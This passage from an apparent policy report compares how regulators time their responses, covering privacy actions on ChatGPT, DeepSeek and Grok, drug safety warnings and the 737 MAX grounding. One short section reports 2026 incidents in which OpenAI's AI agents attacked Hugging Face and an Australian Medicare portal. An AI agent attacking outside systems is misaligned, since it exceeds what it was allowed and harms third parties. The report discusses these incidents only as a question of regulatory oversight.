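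PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind, so none remains after the annulment. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) argues that the Garante's procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. This is true of the fine, but OpenAI had already changed its service in April 2023 to get the restriction lifted, 19 months before the Garante fined it.

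Under the court's reasoning, the Garante would have kept the case if it had reached a final decision before 15 February 2024. A national authority in this position therefore can't know its deadline in advance, because the company and another country's authority determine it. The rule would work the same way if a company created a subsidiary in another country to escape a restriction. OpenAI can't have had that motive, because it created its Irish subsidiary before Italy imposed the restriction.

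### What a national authority can still do

An authority that isn't the lead can still handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects only people there. It can also act if the lead authority declines the case. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, it can take provisional measures when it believes that people's rights need urgent protection. The Court of Rome considered these exceptions and found that none applied.

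Article 66 measures apply only on the authority's own territory and for at most three months. For anything longer, the authority needs an order from the European Data Protection Board. Italy's restriction on ChatGPT lasted 29 days, so the Garante could issue a similar emergency order within the limit today if it could show that the matter was urgent. Ireland's regulator would have to impose any fine, because a fine is not a provisional measure.

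The one-stop shop is a case of sequential dependence created by law. Ireland leads on OpenAI because OpenAI put its subsidiary there, not because Ireland has the largest market or the best technical staff. The arrangement makes sense because a company would otherwise face separate, possibly conflicting investigations of the same conduct in every member state. But the other authorities depend on how quickly the Irish one works, and an authority that has taken no action against ChatGPT since February 2024 may just be following the rule.

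### Canada's three-year investigation

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings on 6 May 2026, just over three years after the federal investigation began. They concluded that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train its early models, and without valid consent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*.

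The four Canadian authorities investigated OpenAI jointly but reached different conclusions. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved because of the changes OpenAI had made or promised. British Columbia and Alberta found it unresolved, because their laws set different criteria for consent and the models still relied on data scraped from the internet. Quebec considered some issues conditionally resolved, but not consent. These decisions add information in the sense relevant to informational cascades, because each authority was free to disagree with the others, and some did.

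OpenAI had already retired the models at issue, so the formal finding came too late to affect them, but Canadians got some improvements before the investigation ended. OpenAI now uses a filter to detect and mask personal information in its training data. It promised further changes within three or six months of the findings, with the last due in early November 2026, and must report to the regulators every quarter until it has made them all.

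### Two days to restrict DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. According to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), on 28 January the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, where they got it, what they used it for and whether they stored it in China. The companies answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that EU data-protection law did not apply to them.

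On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app was no longer in the stores but found that people, including those who had registered earlier, could still reach the service through the website. It concluded that DeepSeek was clearly serving people in Italy and ordered the companies to stop processing those people's data immediately. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the faults, including a privacy policy only in English, data stored in China without the required safeguards and no appointed representative in the EU.

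Ireland's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek for information on 29 January, and South Korea's did so on 31 January. South Korea had new downloads suspended from 15 February until 28 April. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. On 24 January, four days before Italy's first letter, the US Navy had told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, but it was acting as an employer and the instruction applied to no one else.

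The Irish request came one day after the Italian one, which is too soon for the Irish authority to have been waiting for the Italian authority to act. A regulator can hardly draft a set of questions about a new product in a day, so a shared trigger explains the timing better.

DeepSeek had no EU establishment, so Ireland had no special role and every national authority was free to act, as with OpenAI in 2023. The Italian order has no end date, although the Garante reserved further decisions until it had finished investigating. The order covers only the two companies' handling of data from people in Italy. DeepSeek had also released its model's weights, so anyone who had downloaded them could keep using the model without sending data to the companies.

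### Sexualised images made with Grok

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. India's technology ministry demanded an explanation from X on 2 January. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to show how it was protecting British users. X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to Mann (2026) in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*.

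Some governments went further than Ofcom. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok, and opened a formal investigation on 26 January. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Ofcom later described itself, fairly, as "one of the first regulators in the world to act".

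Britain acted despite pressure from the US government. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* reports that Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, accused British ministers of contemplating a "Russia-style" ban on X. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, publicly urged Ofcom to finish its investigation quickly. Meanwhile, her government was doing little about its promised AI bill, and some people blamed this on fear of Washington. Ofcom could investigate without a new bill because it is independent and already had a law to apply.

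The Online Safety Act covers what people see and share on platforms such as X, which limited what Ofcom could investigate. On 3 February, Ofcom said that its case therefore excluded xAI, which developed Grok, and that the Act restricted its ability to examine images made with standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). Britain's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation into X and xAI.

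By 14 October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence and begun deciding whether X had broken the law. It also narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Before it can fine X, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. The fine can be up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

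The investigation has had some effect in the meantime. Ofcom found that accounts with no proof of age could still see some pornography on X, and X fixed this. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, also stopped British users from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with the standalone chatbot. Ofcom had said that it had limited power over that chatbot, so the developer may have acted to avoid further trouble. It changed a centrally served product for one country only.

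Italy's response was milder than in 2023 or 2025. The Garante formally warned people who use tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make deepfakes (Garante Privacy, 2026), but not the companies that provide the tools. The lead-authority rule may explain this, since X has its European headquarters in Dublin, and Ireland's data-protection authority opened an inquiry into the company in February 2026.

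The EU has since also banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the first official complaints about Grok.

### The OpenAI agent incidents

Anyone with an account could see what ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Grok did. But the incidents of summer 2026 began inside OpenAI's systems, so the company and those its agents had attacked had most of the evidence. The best known incident is the July attack on Hugging Face. Another involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

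The AI Office's enforcement powers began only after the Hugging Face attack. It sent developers its first formal information requests on 24 August, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents on 6 November, nearly four months after the attack. Several American states were also investigating by then.

There is no record of anyone in Brussels waiting for the findings of an American investigation. Notice came late because no outsider could observe the events directly. An authority in a small country would have the same difficulty and would probably have less chance of a prompt answer from the developer. Australia's AI Safety Institute, for example, would need OpenAI's cooperation to get an account of the Medicare incident.

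### Did smaller authorities wait for the United States?

The table counts days from the first official action in each episode. It leaves out the agent incidents, where the order is less clear.

| Product | Authority | Days after the first action | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy | 0 | Restriction, later a fine that a court annulled |
| | Canada | 5 | Investigation, with findings after three years |
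| | Spain | 14 | Preliminary investigation |
| | United States (Federal Trade Commission) | About 105, when the press reported it | Information request |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Italy | 0 | Information request, then a restriction on day 2 |
| | Ireland | 1 | Information request |
| | South Korea | 3 | Information request, then suspension of new downloads on day 18 |
| Grok, 2026 | India | 0 | Demand for an explanation |
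| | Britain (Ofcom) | 3 | Information request, then an investigation on day 10 |
| | European Commission | 6 | Order to keep documents, then an investigation on day 24 |
| | Indonesia | 8 | Block |
| | Malaysia | 9 | Block |
| | California | 12 | Investigation |

In the two cases involving an American product, foreign authorities acted before any authority in the United States, the developer's home jurisdiction. Many countries likewise grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 before the United States did. The DeepSeek case is less informative here because the developer's home jurisdiction was China, and the United States was just another country where people used the app.

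Existing law is a better explanation than country size for which regulators could act. The Garante had the GDPR and a president who could sign an emergency order alone. Ofcom had the Online Safety Act, and its case is limited to what the Act covers. The AI Office began making formal demands within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Italy is the clearest example, because the same authority went from restricting ChatGPT to losing the whole case when the only relevant change was the legal status of a subsidiary in Dublin.

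Differences in law only partly explain who acted first. Some officials were also more willing than others to risk being wrong in public. The GDPR gave every EU data protection authority the same power over ChatGPT in March 2023, but only Italy's used it to restrict the service. The US Federal Trade Commission could also have acted sooner under consumer protection law it had enforced for decades.

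Waiting for another country accounts for little of the total delay in these cases. Canada opened its investigation within a week of Italy's order, then took three years to reach its findings. Ofcom took a week to open the Grok investigation and had not issued a provisional decision after nine months. Collecting evidence and hearing the company's side took far longer than any gap between the first authority's action and the next. Authorities imposed restrictions quickly because they did so before the full investigation. OpenAI's service was back in Italy within a month.

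It is harder to say who failed to act. Most countries where people could use these products announced no formal action. Some had no law that applied. Others may have written to the company privately, relied on changes it had already made for someone else, or, within the EU, left the matter to the lead authority. A few may have been waiting to see what a larger regulator did, but a country's reason can't be inferred from the lack of an announcement.

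These episodes are also well known partly because an authority acted. ChatGPT's early privacy problems became an international story when Italy restricted the service. If every authority had waited for another to begin, there might have been no restriction or task force to record. Such cases can show that a smaller authority is able to go first, but not how often it does. To measure that, someone would have to list incidents as they happened, before knowing which ones drew a response, and then count how many authorities did nothing.

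## What do medicines regulators show about waiting?

For medicines, unlike for AI, researchers have recorded when different countries approved the same drug and how many regulators warned about each of a list of drug hazards. The longest delays were in sub-Saharan Africa. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues, 2016) covers 205 vaccines and medicines that the World Health Organization (WHO) cleared for purchase by aid agencies between 2009 and 2012. Typically, four to seven years passed between a company's first application to any regulator and the product's registration in the last of 20 African countries.

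### Three approvals in a row

A product can need three approvals before African patients receive it. The company first registers it in the country that makes it, which for most new drugs is a wealthy one. The WHO then checks that the product is safe, effective and suitable for poorer countries, a step called prequalification. Aid agencies such as UNICEF usually require prequalification before they buy. Finally, each African country registers the product under its own law. Of the 205 products, 44 went through all three steps and the rest through two.

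Ahonkhai and colleagues blame repeated reviews for part of the delay, but they don't estimate how much. Their best evidence comes from the WHO. When a strict regulator had already approved a medicine, prequalification took a median of four months, because the WHO's medicines team didn't repeat the scientific assessment or the factory inspections. Vaccines took 16 months, and the vaccine team repeated much of that work.

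However, the WHO spent nine of those 16 months waiting for manufacturers to answer its questions. Some of the questions may have been unnecessary, but others were about real gaps. For example, some companies had not tested their vaccines on the immunisation schedule that poorer countries use. Repetition therefore explains only part of the 12-month difference between vaccines and medicines.

National registration added a further one to two years, and the national agencies repeated earlier work. Some said they needed to be sure that the product arriving in their country was the one that others had approved. The concern is reasonable, but confirming a product's identity should take much less work than assessing it again.

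For much of the four to seven years, the last country had no application to review. The median gap between a company's first and last applications was 52 months for new drugs and 78 months for the eight vaccines with data. Companies applied late in these markets because they expected little profit there and each country wanted a different set of documents. Such a regulator follows others because the company put its country last. The EU's cybersecurity agency was in much the same position in April 2026, before Anthropic had offered it Mythos.

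All the authors worked for the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which campaigns for faster access, and they had national registration dates for only some of the products. The missing dates could shift the averages, but probably not enough to reduce a delay of years to months.

The same three steps can also go quickly. India licensed the meningitis vaccine MenAfriVac in 2009. The WHO prequalified it and gave its assessment reports to African regulators, who approved the vaccine in 2010.

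### The certificate that makes a country wait

Some countries have rules that make them wait for a foreign regulator. They ask for a certificate of pharmaceutical product, in which that regulator confirms that it has approved the drug. The WHO introduced the certificate in 1969 so that countries with few experts could rely on another regulator's assessment. *Use of the Certificate for Pharmaceutical Products (CPP)* (Rodier, Bujar and colleagues, 2020) covers 173 new drugs that companies submitted to developing pharmaceutical markets in 2016 and 2017. The certificate came from the United States for 66% of them and from the EU for 25%.

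The delay depends on when a country asks for the certificate. A country that requires it with the application can't start its review until the foreign regulator has finished, but the two reviews can overlap if the country asks for it only before final approval.

*Minding the Gap*, by Lara, Kermad and colleagues, compares the rules in 18 markets, including Brazil, China, Egypt and India, with what 14 drug companies did there in 2021 and 2022. Official guidelines in 11 of the markets required the certificate with the application. Five required it later, before approval, and Singapore and South Africa didn't require it. Some regulators were more flexible than their guidelines. In China and Mexico, for instance, companies could sometimes apply first and send the certificate afterwards.

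The researchers had enough data to compare early and late certificates in nine countries. In seven of them, drugs with a late certificate reached both application and approval sooner. A few years earlier, Rodier and colleagues had found that approvals were faster with late certificates in 11 of 12 countries. Across those 12, the median time from a drug's first approval anywhere to its approval in the country was 477 days if the certificate came late and 965 days if it came with the application.

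The 488-day difference is an association, and changing the rule would probably save less time than that, because companies decide when to apply. A company that expects large sales in Brazil will apply there as early as it can, before any certificate exists, and will probably answer the regulator's questions quickly. Its drug might have arrived sooner under either rule. The 12-country medians also mix fast and slow countries.

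But some of the effect must be real, because a company cannot attach a certificate that no one has issued. In Brazil, companies that sent the certificate later typically applied 121 days before the drug's first approval anywhere in the world, and in Mexico they typically applied 70 days before it. They could not have applied that early if the certificate had been required with the application.

A regulator can also regularly come second without waiting for anyone. Of the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2014 and 2018, 71% had not yet been authorised in any other country, according to *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs*. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which covers 2013 to 2023, finds that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved the same drugs as the FDA only about a month later on average. This average is rough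 because it is based on calendar years, and in a few cases the gap was nine years or more in either direction. Still, the EMA could hardly have waited for American decisions and then completed its own reviews in a month. The two agencies usually review a drug in the same period, and the FDA tends to finish first.

### Late access and late protection

When a country approves a drug late, its patients go without the benefits. Late warnings about dangerous drugs are a closer parallel to an agreed fix for AI, because the product is already in use and delay leaves people exposed to the harm.

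Indecision also has opposite effects before and after approval. Nobody can sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, so while the regulator is undecided, local patients are protected from any hidden dangers but also miss the benefits. Rare side effects may be discovered abroad before any local patient takes the drug. Once a drug is on sale, it stays on sale while the regulator is undecided, and some of the evidence the regulator is waiting for will come from injuries to local patients.

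Most AI products go on sale without prior approval, so a regulator that waits is usually like a drug regulator that has not yet warned about a medicine already on sale. The long approval delays in Africa are therefore a poor guide to the harm from a late AI fix. They are more relevant to an institute waiting for access to an unreleased model.

### Which regulators warn, and how late

Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, searched the websites of the British, Dutch, French and Spanish regulators for withdrawals and safety letters to doctors about 185 new medicines that the EMA approved between 2001 and 2010. The British and French regulators both published 63 of these notices, and the British regulator published 52 of them first. The median gap between the two was 12 days.

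That order is too regular to be chance, but it doesn't show that France was waiting for Britain. The manufacturer and the regulator agree on the text of such a letter before it is sent, so several countries may have been handling the same letter at once. Companies must also report deaths directly to the largest regulators. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* compares five authorities and finds that four require a report within 15 days, while China requires a preliminary notice within 24 hours. When regulators receive the same information, one may publish later simply because it is slower. The French regulator was slower than the other three on average, but it also issued warnings about the most medicines.

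Even if France had been following Britain, a 12-day wait would have done little harm compared with having no warning at all. Only 20 of the 95 notices in the study came from all four regulators, and 16 appeared in just one country.

Outside Europe, regulators agreed even less often. *Comparative Analysis of Medicines Safety Advisories* (Perry, Bhasale and colleagues, 2019) found 1,441 advisories about 680 drug risks in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States from 2007 to 2016. The four regulators made the same decision on whether to warn only 10% of the time, according to the researchers' institution, the University of Sydney (2019). *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory* (Brennan, 2019) reports that, for medicines approved in their own countries, Britain's regulator warned about 52.4% of the risks, Canada's 49.9%, the United States' 41.0% and Australia's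 29.6%.

A regulator that issued no advisory may still have acted. Gerald Dal Pan, who ran the FDA office responsible for monitoring drug safety, said in reply to the study that regulators mainly communicate new risks by changing a medicine's official prescribing information. Each also has its own criteria for issuing a separate advisory. He added that regulators share information mainly to understand one another's reasons rather than to reach agreement.

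The comparison shows how often regulators warned, but not how long the later ones took. Bhasale (2021), in *Communicating post-market safety risks of medicines with regulatory safety advisories*, measured the delays for new drugs approved in Australia between 2010 and 2016. These drugs had 73 safety concerns that led at least one of the same four regulators to issue an advisory, and Australia issued advisories for 15 of them. Australia's delay behind another regulator averaged 10.1 months in the eight cases where she could measure it. The average was 3.3 months for Britain, 4.9 for Canada and 8.8 for the United States, although the American figure is based on only four cases.

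About half of the Australian advisories named another regulator's action as the trigger. No government that delayed its AI laws has said so clearly that it was following another. But the advisories only identify what prompted Australia to act. They don't show that it waited, because it may not have known about the hazard earlier. A smaller country sees fewer cases of a rare side effect. If a drug harms one user in 10,000 and Australia has 10,000 users, it can expect one case. The United States, with about 13 times the population, can expect 13 at the same rate of use.

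However, a lack of information can't explain the whole 10 months, because that period starts when another regulator publishes its warning. By then Australia's regulator could read at least a summary of the evidence. A shortage of staff or a different view of the risk more likely explains the rest of the delay.

Australia didn't always follow other regulators. Bhasale also checked a larger set of advisories, covering older drugs as well as new ones. Australia warned about 89 safety concerns in that set, and was the first or only one of the four regulators to do so for 49 of them. Its delay for the other 40 averaged just under 10 months.

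Peru and Chile depend much more heavily on one foreign regulator, the FDA. In *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products*, Pérez-Salazar, Yataco-Camarena and Rodríguez-Tanta (2026) reviewed 153 notices about side effects that the two countries' regulators published between 2014 and 2023. The regulators relied mainly on FDA alerts. The researchers found only one notice that began with a local report, a Peruvian warning about severe skin reactions to tuberculosis drugs. The study didn't measure how long the two regulators took to respond to the FDA.

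Copying FDA alerts is sensible for a regulator with few staff, and it probably brings Peruvian doctors many warnings they would otherwise miss. But the copied notices add almost no independent evidence, like later decisions in an informational cascade. The FDA is also less likely to spot a danger that mainly affects patients in Peru, so a country needs some ability to detect hazards itself, as the tuberculosis warning shows.

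Following other regulators may also protect a regulator's reputation. *Organizational Reputations and the Observability of Public Warnings in 10 Pharmaceutical Markets* proposes that the media pay less attention to a regulator's mistakes if it "shadows" the decisions of regulators known for their expertise. If so, fear of blame would encourage regulators to copy one another in medicine as well, though it would be hard to tell whether they did so for this reason or because they were short of staff.

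### Canada saw a risk first and warned last

A regulator can find a danger early and still leave others to announce it, as happened with the diabetes drug canagliflozin. In 2013 Health Canada initially refused to approve the drug, citing the risk of lower limb amputation. It approved the drug ten months later, with prescribing information that mentioned skin ulcers and poor circulation but not amputation. *Communicating emerging risks of SGLT2 inhibitors* (2020), a paper in Bhasale's thesis, reports that three years passed before any regulator issued a public warning.

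The EMA issued that warning in 2016. The FDA followed after 19 days and Australia after 39. Health Canada took 216 days.

The same study traced warnings about five risks of canagliflozin and two related drugs. The table shows how many days after the first advisory each regulator issued its own.

| Risk | United States | EU | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 0 | 42 | 38 | 90 |
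| Amputation | 19 | 0 | 216 | 39 |
| Bone fracture | 0 | No advisory | 402 | No advisory |
| Severe genital and urinary infections | 0 | No advisory | No advisory | No advisory |
| Acute kidney injury | 242 | No advisory | 0 | No advisory |

No regulator was first on all five risks. The United States was first on three, the EU on amputation, and Canada on kidney injury. A regulator that followed only the FDA would have learned of the kidney risk eight months late.

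The regulators disagreed about the evidence on fractures. The FDA said that canagliflozin caused bone loss, while the EMA stated in its prescribing information that the drug did not adversely affect bone density after two years. Both apparently used the same trial. The lack of an EU advisory on fractures is therefore not evidence that Europe was late to adopt a measure both regulators agreed on.

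The amputation figures give a rough idea of the harm waiting can do. In one trial of patients at high risk of heart disease, those on canagliflozin had 5.9 amputations per 1,000 patients a year, compared with 2.8 on a placebo. Among 10,000 similar patients, that difference amounts to about 18 extra amputations over Canada's 216-day wait, and about 93 over the three years before anyone warned the public.

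These are upper limits, because they assume that a warning would have made every patient stop taking the drug at once. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) found that advisories in four countries had only a modest average association with changes in drug use. In 2013 the increase in amputations was not statistically significant, so Health Canada had a reason for caution then, but it had much less after the EMA's warning. Bhasale and her co-authors suggest that Canada and Australia partly rely on the larger agencies to identify risks and decide on a response, but no Canadian official has said on record that Health Canada was waiting.

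A regulator that warns too early can also do harm. *Achieving synchrony* (Hammad, Sabrdaran and Heim, 2024) describes how patients moved to similar drugs after regulators announced that they were investigating one antidepressant. Those drugs later turned out to carry the same risk. All three authors work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in fewer premature warnings, but the problem is real. A warning about one AI model could likewise send users to another with the same flaw.

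### Drugs that stay on sale

Regulators can be slow to withdraw a drug even when they have no other regulator to follow. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. More than two years after the first reported death, 47% of the 81 drugs launched after 1950 were still on sale everywhere they had been marketed. The delay had not shortened over 60 years.

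This period ends with the first withdrawal in any country, so it measures the leader's delay but not the followers'. Some of that delay was justified, because in 83% of cases the evidence came from reports about individual patients, which rarely prove that a drug caused a death. A regulator that withdrew every drug after one such report would remove many useful ones.

We can learn more about followers from how countries differed after the first withdrawal. Sixteen of the drugs stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. The painkiller metamizole is an extreme case. The first reported death was in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

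Not all these countries were late. Onakpoya and colleagues note that a side effect may be more common in some populations than others, and that a risky drug may be much cheaper than the alternatives. Regulators can also choose different remedies for the same danger. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone because of deaths from liver damage, while the United States, which also accepted that the drug was dangerous, at first required closer monitoring of patients' livers.

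### The vaccine pauses of March 2021

Following other regulators can also make a regulator act faster. On 11 March 2021 Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots, and Norway and Iceland did the same that day. Germany, France, Italy and Spain stopped using it on 15 March, although the EMA had advised countries to continue.

Germany's vaccine regulator had its own evidence, having counted seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain. Italy more clearly followed other countries. Nicola Magrini, the head of the Italian medicines agency, told the newspaper la Repubblica that the choice was political and that Italy had stopped using the vaccine because several European countries, including Germany and France, had done so. The timing is consistent with his account.

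On 18 March the EMA concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, but it could not rule out a link with the rare clots. Italy, France and Germany resumed vaccination the next day. In April the EMA said the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect, and Denmark dropped the vaccine altogether.

Whether Italy was right to stop depends on who would have received the vaccine during those four days. By early April the EMA had reviewed 86 cases of the rare clots, 18 of them fatal, after about 25 million people had received the vaccine, or about one reported death for every 1.4 million people. In mid-March COVID-19 was killing more than 300 people a day in Italy, a country of about 59 million, so the average resident's risk of dying from it over four days was about one in 50,000. A vaccine that prevented only half of those deaths would still have been much safer than going without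 it for four days.

The average is misleading, though, because Italy was giving many of these doses to teachers and police officers, who were mostly far less likely to die of COVID-19 than the elderly. The clots also seemed to be more common in younger people, and doctors may not have reported every case. A short pause was much easier to defend for a healthy 30-year-old than for a 70-year-old.

Italy could have continued vaccinating older people while the EMA investigated, because the review did not depend on Italy's pause. Britain kept using the vaccine and later offered younger adults an alternative. Pérez-Salazar and colleagues report that Chile's regulator continuously monitored the same vaccine for two other rare reactions. Italy acted quickly against a possible hazard by copying a complete stop, but it withheld the vaccine from the people who most needed protection.

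## Do aviation authorities wait for the country that certified the aircraft?

Every type of airliner has a designated lead regulator, whereas no rule decides which medicines regulator should act first. Under the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, the State of Design leads. This is the country responsible for the aircraft's design. For Boeing aircraft it is the United States, whose regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Regulators around the world routinely adopted the FAA's approvals, according to Claims Journal (2019). But in March 2019 some 40 countries barred the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*.

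### How one country's order reaches the others

The State of Design certifies a new type of aircraft, and other countries then validate it by reviewing that certification instead of repeating it. Repeating it would take a lot of work. *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Accidents*, by Canada's House of Commons transport committee, cites testimony that certifying the Airbus A220 took about 160,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 90 people.

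If a fault emerges later, an authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or change how crews fly it. Each directive applies only to operators and aircraft under that authority's jurisdiction, so ICAO's standards require the State of Design to send its safety orders to the countries where the aircraft are registered. Those countries can adopt an order directly or assess it and make their own decision.

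Australia and Canada appear to adopt many foreign directives directly. Australia's regulator distributes the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019), an order about older 737s, in its original text. Canada adopted the FAA's directive after the first 737 MAX crash and then added its own requirements. Neither example proves that foreign directives become binding automatically. Where they do, the adopting country avoids the delay of a second review, but it also adopts any mistakes made by the State of Design.

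The United States writes its own rule even when it agrees with a foreign one. In February 2019 the FAA published a proposed directive that relied on one from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA had first issued its directive in 2018, at least seven weeks earlier, and the American version was still only a proposal. The usual delay can't be inferred from one example, but a researcher could measure it by pairing the two agencies' directives, since both agencies date and publish them.

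### The months between the two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down, and the crew could not overcome it. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed the procedure for pilots, who now had to memorise two of its five steps.

Canada made its pilots memorise all five within two weeks of the crash, which was at most five days after the FAA's directive. A follower can evidently adopt a foreign order and improve on it within days when the change is procedural.

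The FAA also estimated that, without further action, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life. Transport Canada received these findings but did not ask for the detailed analysis until after the second crash, according to the transport committee. No country had grounded the aircraft when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air crash, killing 157 people.

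Boeing was already working on a change to MCAS. The FAA expected to make the change compulsory by April, according to the *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), which it sent to other authorities the day after the Ethiopian crash. The redesign was close to an agreed fix, but only Boeing could write it. Other countries could have grounded the aircraft until the redesign was ready, but they let it fly.

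No official has said that a country wanted to ground the MAX that winter but waited for the FAA. More likely, other countries trusted the FAA's directive. That trust probably did far more harm than some countries grounding the plane a few days after others in March.

A validating authority such as Canada's would also have struggled to find the problem itself. Jodi Diamant, an engineer at Pratt & Whitney Canada, told the committee that a validating authority looks for "a needle in a haystack" if the manufacturer and the first authority haven't identified a risk. Canada had asked about MCAS in 2016, but its review relied on the FAA's, and Boeing had withheld critical information from the FAA.

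But Canada didn't use all the independence it had. On a test flight in November 2016, its pilots saw the autopilot unexpectedly pitch the nose up and start a climb. Boeing replied that it had designed the system to do this. Transport Canada wrote to the FAA that it was still concerned. It then approved the aircraft in June 2017, before the question was resolved, to avoid delaying deliveries to Canadian airlines. Officials told the committee that such letters are routine and that a serious risk would have stopped the approval. The letter wasn't about the fault that caused the crashes, so an answer might not have prevented them.

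### Who grounded the MAX first

China acted first, on the day after the Ethiopian crash. The table gives the reasons that five authorities stated at the time.

| Authority | Date in March 2019 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | Both crashes involved newly delivered aircraft and happened during take-off |
| EU | 12 | The two crashes might have had similar causes |
| Canada | 13 | Expert advice based on the latest information from the crashes |
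| United States | 13, hours after Canada | Evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data showed similarities |
| Thailand (MAX 9 only) | 13, effective on the 14th | No evident measures by Boeing or the State of Design to manage the risk |

By the evening of 12 March, Ethiopia, Britain, Indonesia, Australia and Singapore had also acted, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019).

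China and the EU had no better evidence than the FAA, but the FAA required more proof. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2019) says only that similar causes "cannot be excluded", and it records that there was no foreign directive to follow. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) quotes the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, as saying the agency had been "resolute that we would not take action until we had data". The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites information that investigators developed on 13 March.

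Requiring that much proof is hard to defend when a mistaken grounding leads to some cancelled flights and a mistaken delay could lead to another deadly crash. Elwell's position had some basis, though. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, later said that nobody had yet ruled out pilot error or terrorism in Ethiopia, and an authority that grounds a type after every unexplained crash will often ground a safe one.

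China's decision was unusual because its regulator had historically followed the FAA, according to the Reuters journalist Goh. Goh also reports that Chinese airlines had 97 of the 371 aircraft in service, more than airlines in any other country. Grounding them was expensive, which suggests that the safety concern was real. But China was also developing its own airliner, wanted recognition as a safety regulator and was in a trade dispute with the United States. The regulator's deputy head denied that trade influenced the decision.

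The 40 decisions were not all made independently. Macao's authority, the AACM, gave other authorities' precautions as one of its two reasons for suspending MAX flights. No airline was flying the MAX there and Macao had none on its register, so following the other authorities disrupted no flights.

Canada's case is less clear. Critics accused it of following the United States, but Garneau told the committee that he had decided independently, several hours before the FAA. He and his officials said they acted on satellite data that arrived that morning. The FAA also relied on satellite data, which explains the near-identical timing better than imitation does. Canada may still have copied the American standard of proof, since dozens of countries had acted without that data.

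### The return to service

The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. Its clearance covered only U.S. airlines and U.S.-registered aircraft, and the FAA told other authorities they had to take their own actions. Canada and the EU cleared the aircraft in January 2021, Australia in February and China in December.

The EU's decision came about ten weeks after the American one, a gap equal to roughly a tenth of the time the aircraft was grounded in Europe. The gap was short partly because EASA, Canada and Brazil examined the changes alongside the FAA instead of waiting for it to finish.

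Canadian officials told the committee that this early involvement changed the result. They said Canada pushed for compulsory simulator training, which Boeing accepted in early 2020, months before any country cleared the aircraft. Canada also wanted crews to be able to switch off a distracting stall warning. The officials had an interest in stressing their own influence, but the simulator training shows what a follower can gain by joining a review before the leader decides. If Canada had demanded the training after November 2020, it would have been too late for the first American flights.

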